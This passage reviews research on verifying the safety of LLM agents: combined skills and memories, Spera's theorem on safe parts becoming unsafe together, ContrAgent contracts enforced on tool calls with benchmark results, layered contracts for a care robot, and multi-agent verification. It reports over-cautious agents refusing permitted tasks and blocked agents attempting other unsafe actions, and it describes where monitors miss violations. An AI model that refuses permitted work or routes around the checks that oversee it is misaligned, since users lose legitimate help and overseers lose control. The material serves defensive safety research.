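Zhang and colleagues also calculate how many combinations there are. They treat prompts and skills as one group, which gives three groups along with memory and tools. If each group holds n items, the number of ways to combine items from at least two groups, with at most one from each, is

3n² + n³.

Ten items per group give 1,300 combinations, and 100 per group give just over a million. At that size, each new item adds 10,200 more. The true number is higher because an agent often retrieves several memories for one task. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which skills that were harmless on their own made an agent perform worse when combined.

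Testing the whole harness after each update can still miss the problem, because the tests may not include a task that both updates affect. In the bank example, a test would reveal the problem only if it involved both Bob and the new account.

Zhang and colleagues therefore keep a record of which items have interacted or plausibly could. After an update, a program looks for new interactions near the changed items, and a smaller language model discards the implausible ones. While the agent runs, a safety check happens only when all the items in a recorded interaction are in use. This method checked 20% to 34% of actions and cut pair failures across the three benchmarks from 43 to 3. Checking every action left one failure, and a method that retests the whole harness after each update left 12. The checks used each benchmark's own definition of unsafe behaviour, whereas developers of a real agent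 would have to write their own.

### A theorem about combined capabilities

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a general proof that safe parts can be unsafe together. The proof treats each agent as a set of capabilities and uses rules of the form "an agent with all of these capabilities also gains that one". A set is safe if applying the rules repeatedly never produces a forbidden capability.

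The theorem is that two safe sets of capabilities can be unsafe when combined. The proof uses only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and one rule: u₁ and u₂ together give f. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ can't reach f, but the two agents together can. In the bank example, u₁ is Bob's authorisation, u₂ is the agent's knowledge of the account, and f is Bob's access to it.

Two safe sets can be unsafe together only because the rule joins its preconditions with "and". If every rule had just one precondition, one of the two agents could already reach alone anything they could reach together. A rule with three preconditions can produce the triple failures, in which every pair is safe but all three together are not.

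Spera acknowledges that the mathematical observation isn't new. Similar results exist in logic programming, and security researchers have studied for decades how harmless permissions can combine into a dangerous one. The paper's contribution is to apply the idea to AI agents. Spera concludes that validating components individually gives developers no formal guarantee that the combined system is safe, however carefully they design the components.

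That conclusion holds only if the individual checks ignore what other components might add. Let M₁ be the agent with u₁. The triple ⟨true, M₁, f is never reached⟩ is false because some environments supply u₂, but ⟨u₂ is never available, M₁, f is never reached⟩ is true. To use the second triple in a proof about the whole system, an engineer has to prove that its assumption holds. If the second agent supplies u₂, the engineer can't do this, and the proof correctly fails. If the second agent is guaranteed never to make u₂ available to M₁, the assumption holds and the combination is provably safe.

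The theorem shows that a system can be unsafe even when each part is safe, but it doesn't affect proofs whose contracts mention the joint condition. Spera distinguishes this failure from a component violating its guarantee, since both agents behave correctly. In contract terms, the system fails because an assumption missing from the contracts doesn't hold.

Spera also shows that a joint check can determine whether a group of agents is safe. The group is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include some minimal unsafe set, such as u₁ and u₂. If the rules are known, a program can quickly compute everything the pooled capabilities lead to. But knowing the rules is difficult. If nobody has recorded that u₁ and u₂ together give f, the joint check will miss the danger, and engineers will have no reason to mention u₂ in a contract.

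Rules with several preconditions seem to be common. Spera examined 900 recorded tasks in which agents used several tools, and 42.6% contained at least one step with several preconditions. The figure doesn't measure danger, because most such steps are harmless. For example, a travel agent may need both a price and a visa check before it can book a flight. For over half of the tasks, the figure also depends on an automatic rule for detecting these dependencies, which people checked on only a tenth of the sample.

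### Contracts over tool calls

Developers can also state a joint condition on the agent's tool calls. For example, a rule that Bob must never read the BoA account applies whichever combination of prompts and memories produced the call. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and enforces such rules as contracts.

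The contracts use tests that a program can evaluate exactly, such as whether the agent called a certain tool, how often it has done so, or whether an amount is below a limit. Words such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" turn these tests into requirements on the whole sequence of calls. The assumption covers what the agent doesn't control, including tool results, user input, permissions and the actions of other agents. The guarantee covers what the agent must do if the assumption holds.

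In the paper's example, the guarantee is that an approval must occur, that no refund may come before it, and that no refund may exceed $42. If the agent proposes a $50 refund after approval, ContrAgent blocks the call before the money moves and sends the agent a message explaining which contract it would have broken. Checking each call on its own could enforce the $42 limit, but not the rule that approval comes first.

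During a session, it may be too early to tell whether an assumption or a guarantee will hold. If the agent must send a confirmation after each refund, a missing confirmation isn't yet a violation, because the agent could still send it. ContrAgent therefore counts a condition as failed during the session only if nothing that happens later could make it true:

| Assumption | Guarantee | Status during the session |
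|---|---|---|
| Can no longer hold | Any | Idle: the contract requires nothing |
| Could still hold | Can no longer hold | Fail: the agent broke the contract |
| Could still hold | Could still hold | Active |

The contract's status becomes final when the session ends. It is idle if the assumption was false, and failed if the assumption was true but the guarantee was false.

This definition has the same weakness as plain implication, which Abadi and Lamport corrected by requiring a guarantee to hold for longer than its assumption. Suppose the refund contract also assumes that an authorisation service always gives valid answers. The agent proposes a $50 refund at step 5, and the service gives its first invalid answer at step 60. A live monitor blocks the refund at step 5. But if ContrAgent scores a recording of a session in which the refund went through, the final status is idle, because the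 assumption was false for the session as a whole. Xiao and colleagues prove that live monitoring and later scoring agree about "nothing bad ever happens" guarantees, but only for sessions in which the assumption holds.

ContrAgent also checks for conflicts between contracts. One might require more than seven calls to a tool while another allows at most five. If the contracts can't all be satisfied together, it finds the smallest conflicting groups and reports those whose assumptions can hold at the same time. This catches contradictory rules but not missing ones. In the bank example, no contracts conflict, so a person has to realise that Bob's access should be forbidden.

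### How well the contracts worked

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking, healthcare and hotels. Each task comes with a written procedure that either permits or forbids what the customer wants. The table shows average results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks per field:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Extra time per task |
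|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

Putting the procedure in the prompt made the agent too cautious, especially when the procedure was long. With ten or more constraints, the agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks, whereas with ContrAgent it completed at least 77% however long the procedure was.

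The same contracts also worked with a different model. When Xiao and colleagues switched to the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share of forbidden tasks blocked fell from 94% to 45% with the procedure in the prompt, but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. The contracts cover only tool calls, so changing the model's weights doesn't make them invalid. However, the share of permitted tasks the agent completed fell from 90% to 68%.

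Xiao and colleagues got less favourable results when they applied the contracts to recordings of 23 models on the same benchmark. They detected only about 75% of the unsafe runs overall, and 55% of 95 unsafe runs for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the table. They attribute the misses to rules that the contracts didn't cover, because correcting errors in how the program read the agent's main action made almost no difference.

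The number of violations a monitor reports also depends heavily on which rules it includes. On τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the field. When Xiao and colleagues also required every attempt to follow the rules, the figure fell to zero in all three fields. Most of the drop came from one rule, which forbids the agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the figures were 59%, 26% and 19%.

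Blocking an agent's bad calls doesn't ensure that it finishes the task safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, highlights an experiment in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because a blocked agent often tried something else unsafe or got stuck. The experiment used two fairly small models, and nobody has replicated its exact figures. ContrAgent's much better results on SOPBench suggest that the outcome depends on the tasks, the model and the feedback an agent gets after a block.

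ContrAgent can enforce only what is visible in tool calls, so harmful advice in an ordinary reply needs a different check. A language model helped write the contracts and people reviewed them before use, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work without that review.

### Probabilistic contracts in layers

Some safety questions, such as whether a plan matches what the user meant, have no exact test. Bensalem and colleagues argue that agents therefore need contracts that hold with an estimated probability, arranged in at least three layers. In their example, a caregiver asks a care robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water if needed, and avoid disturbing anyone who is resting.

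- The user layer compares the plan with the request, the rules and the caregiver's permissions. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water.
- The operational layer uses sensor data to decide whether the robot is certified to act in the present conditions. It blocks the visit to room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and limits the robot's speed in a dimly lit corridor.
- The functional layer controls the robot's movements as they happen. It stops the robot when a resident steps into its path, and limits the force of its arm when it hands over the water.

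Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption, so the three contracts form a non-circular chain, and their probabilities combine by the rules described earlier for assurance cases. If a later layer can't carry out the plan, for example because furniture blocks the way in room 18, it reports back and the user layer makes a new plan.

Bensalem and colleagues claim that no single layer could do all this, because the necessary information arrives at different times. A check of the plan alone can't distinguish between two runs with the same plan if room 15 is open in one and closed in the other. Two runs with the same plan and conditions can also involve different movements.

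This shows that some checks have to wait, but not that three separate components must do the checking. One program could run throughout and check the plan, the conditions and the movements in turn. Bensalem and colleagues respond that such a program would implicitly contain the same three stages. That makes their claim more about when checks must happen than about how to organise the software. The scheme also fits a robot better than an agent that issues refunds, which has no movements to control.

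They discuss several objections and unsolved problems themselves:

- Each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it, so standard statistical methods for independent tests don't apply. For now, they regard their formulas as a target for certification and not as usable certificates.
- If developers replace the language model, the contracts keep their form but all the probabilities need new estimates. The same presumably applies to an agent that keeps updating its own memory and prompts.
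- An ordinary contract promises nothing once its assumption fails, even slightly. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer guarantees that weaken in proportion to the violation. This requires a way to measure how far one behaviour is from another, which exists for times and physical signals but not for the meaning of a plan.
- Three checks in sequence take time, so they limit the proposal to agents that plan more slowly than the checks run.
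- A layer that blocks every action is perfectly safe and useless, and the framework doesn't address this trade-off.

Some researchers would rather train models to behave safely than surround them with contracts. Bensalem and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary, but doubt that training alone could satisfy a certifier. Their paper presents no experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how well the layers would work in a real agent.

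### Systems of many agents

When several agents work together, each is part of the others' environment. In a systematic search that ended on 29 May 2026, Dantas and colleagues found no general method for verifying a system of agents part by part. They list problems that can't be found by checking each agent separately, such as agents confusing their roles, trusting each other too readily, or passing on errors that grow into larger failures.

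Two of the 38 studies verify systems with several agents, one of which is a group of factory robots that share out tasks. But both studies merge the whole system into a single finite machine before checking it. This monolithic verification runs into state explosion as the number of agents grows. In the worst case, all known methods for checking several finite machines running together take time that grows exponentially with the machines' combined size.

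Questions about what a group of agents could achieve by cooperating can be harder still. Efficient algorithms can answer them if every agent sees the full state of the system, but no algorithm can answer all of them if agents have only partial information and remember everything they have seen. Dantas and colleagues consider partial information the realistic case, because language-model agents don't see each other's internal reasoning. But real agents have limited memory, so this impossibility result doesn't strictly apply to them.

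Some tools in the survey are called compositional in a different sense. They divide the requirements on one agent into separate properties for its memory, its tool calls and the points at which a person must approve an action. This division is safe because an agent that has each property has all of them. Spera's theorem instead concerns several agents that each have the same property, such as never reaching f alone, but can lose it when combined.

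Dantas and colleagues recommend assume-guarantee contracts between agents. For example, one agent could guarantee that it approves a refund only after checking the order, and the agent that issues refunds could rely on that guarantee. ContrAgent's contracts can express the issuing agent's assumption, since they treat other agents as part of the environment. But Xiao and colleagues leave combining contracts across agents to future work. If the approving agent also relied on the issuing agent's description of the order, the argument would be circular. A proof would then have to show that each agent relies only on what the other has done at earlier steps.

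The contracts would also have to cover messages between agents. In Bensalem and colleagues' scheme, the user layer checks that a request comes from an authorised person, but it doesn't check messages from other agents. They suggest adding a layer that traces every instruction back to a person with the authority to give it. Dantas and colleagues propose verifying the communication protocol, for instance to show that agents can't end up waiting for each other forever or gain unintended permissions.

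The methods described earlier for teams of agents that learn by trial and error handle mutual obligations, but they need a finite model of everything relevant to safety. Nobody has such a model for agents that communicate in ordinary language and use general-purpose tools. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* offers a partial alternative. Agents prove that particular actions respect agreed terms, but each new combination of modules still needs its own compatibility check.

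Even for single agents, the evidence is limited. Dantas and colleagues gave their lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main claims, usually because each claim rested on one study in a narrow setting. Their survey is also limited, since one person selected the studies and a repeat search in September 2026 found ten relevant papers that it had missed.
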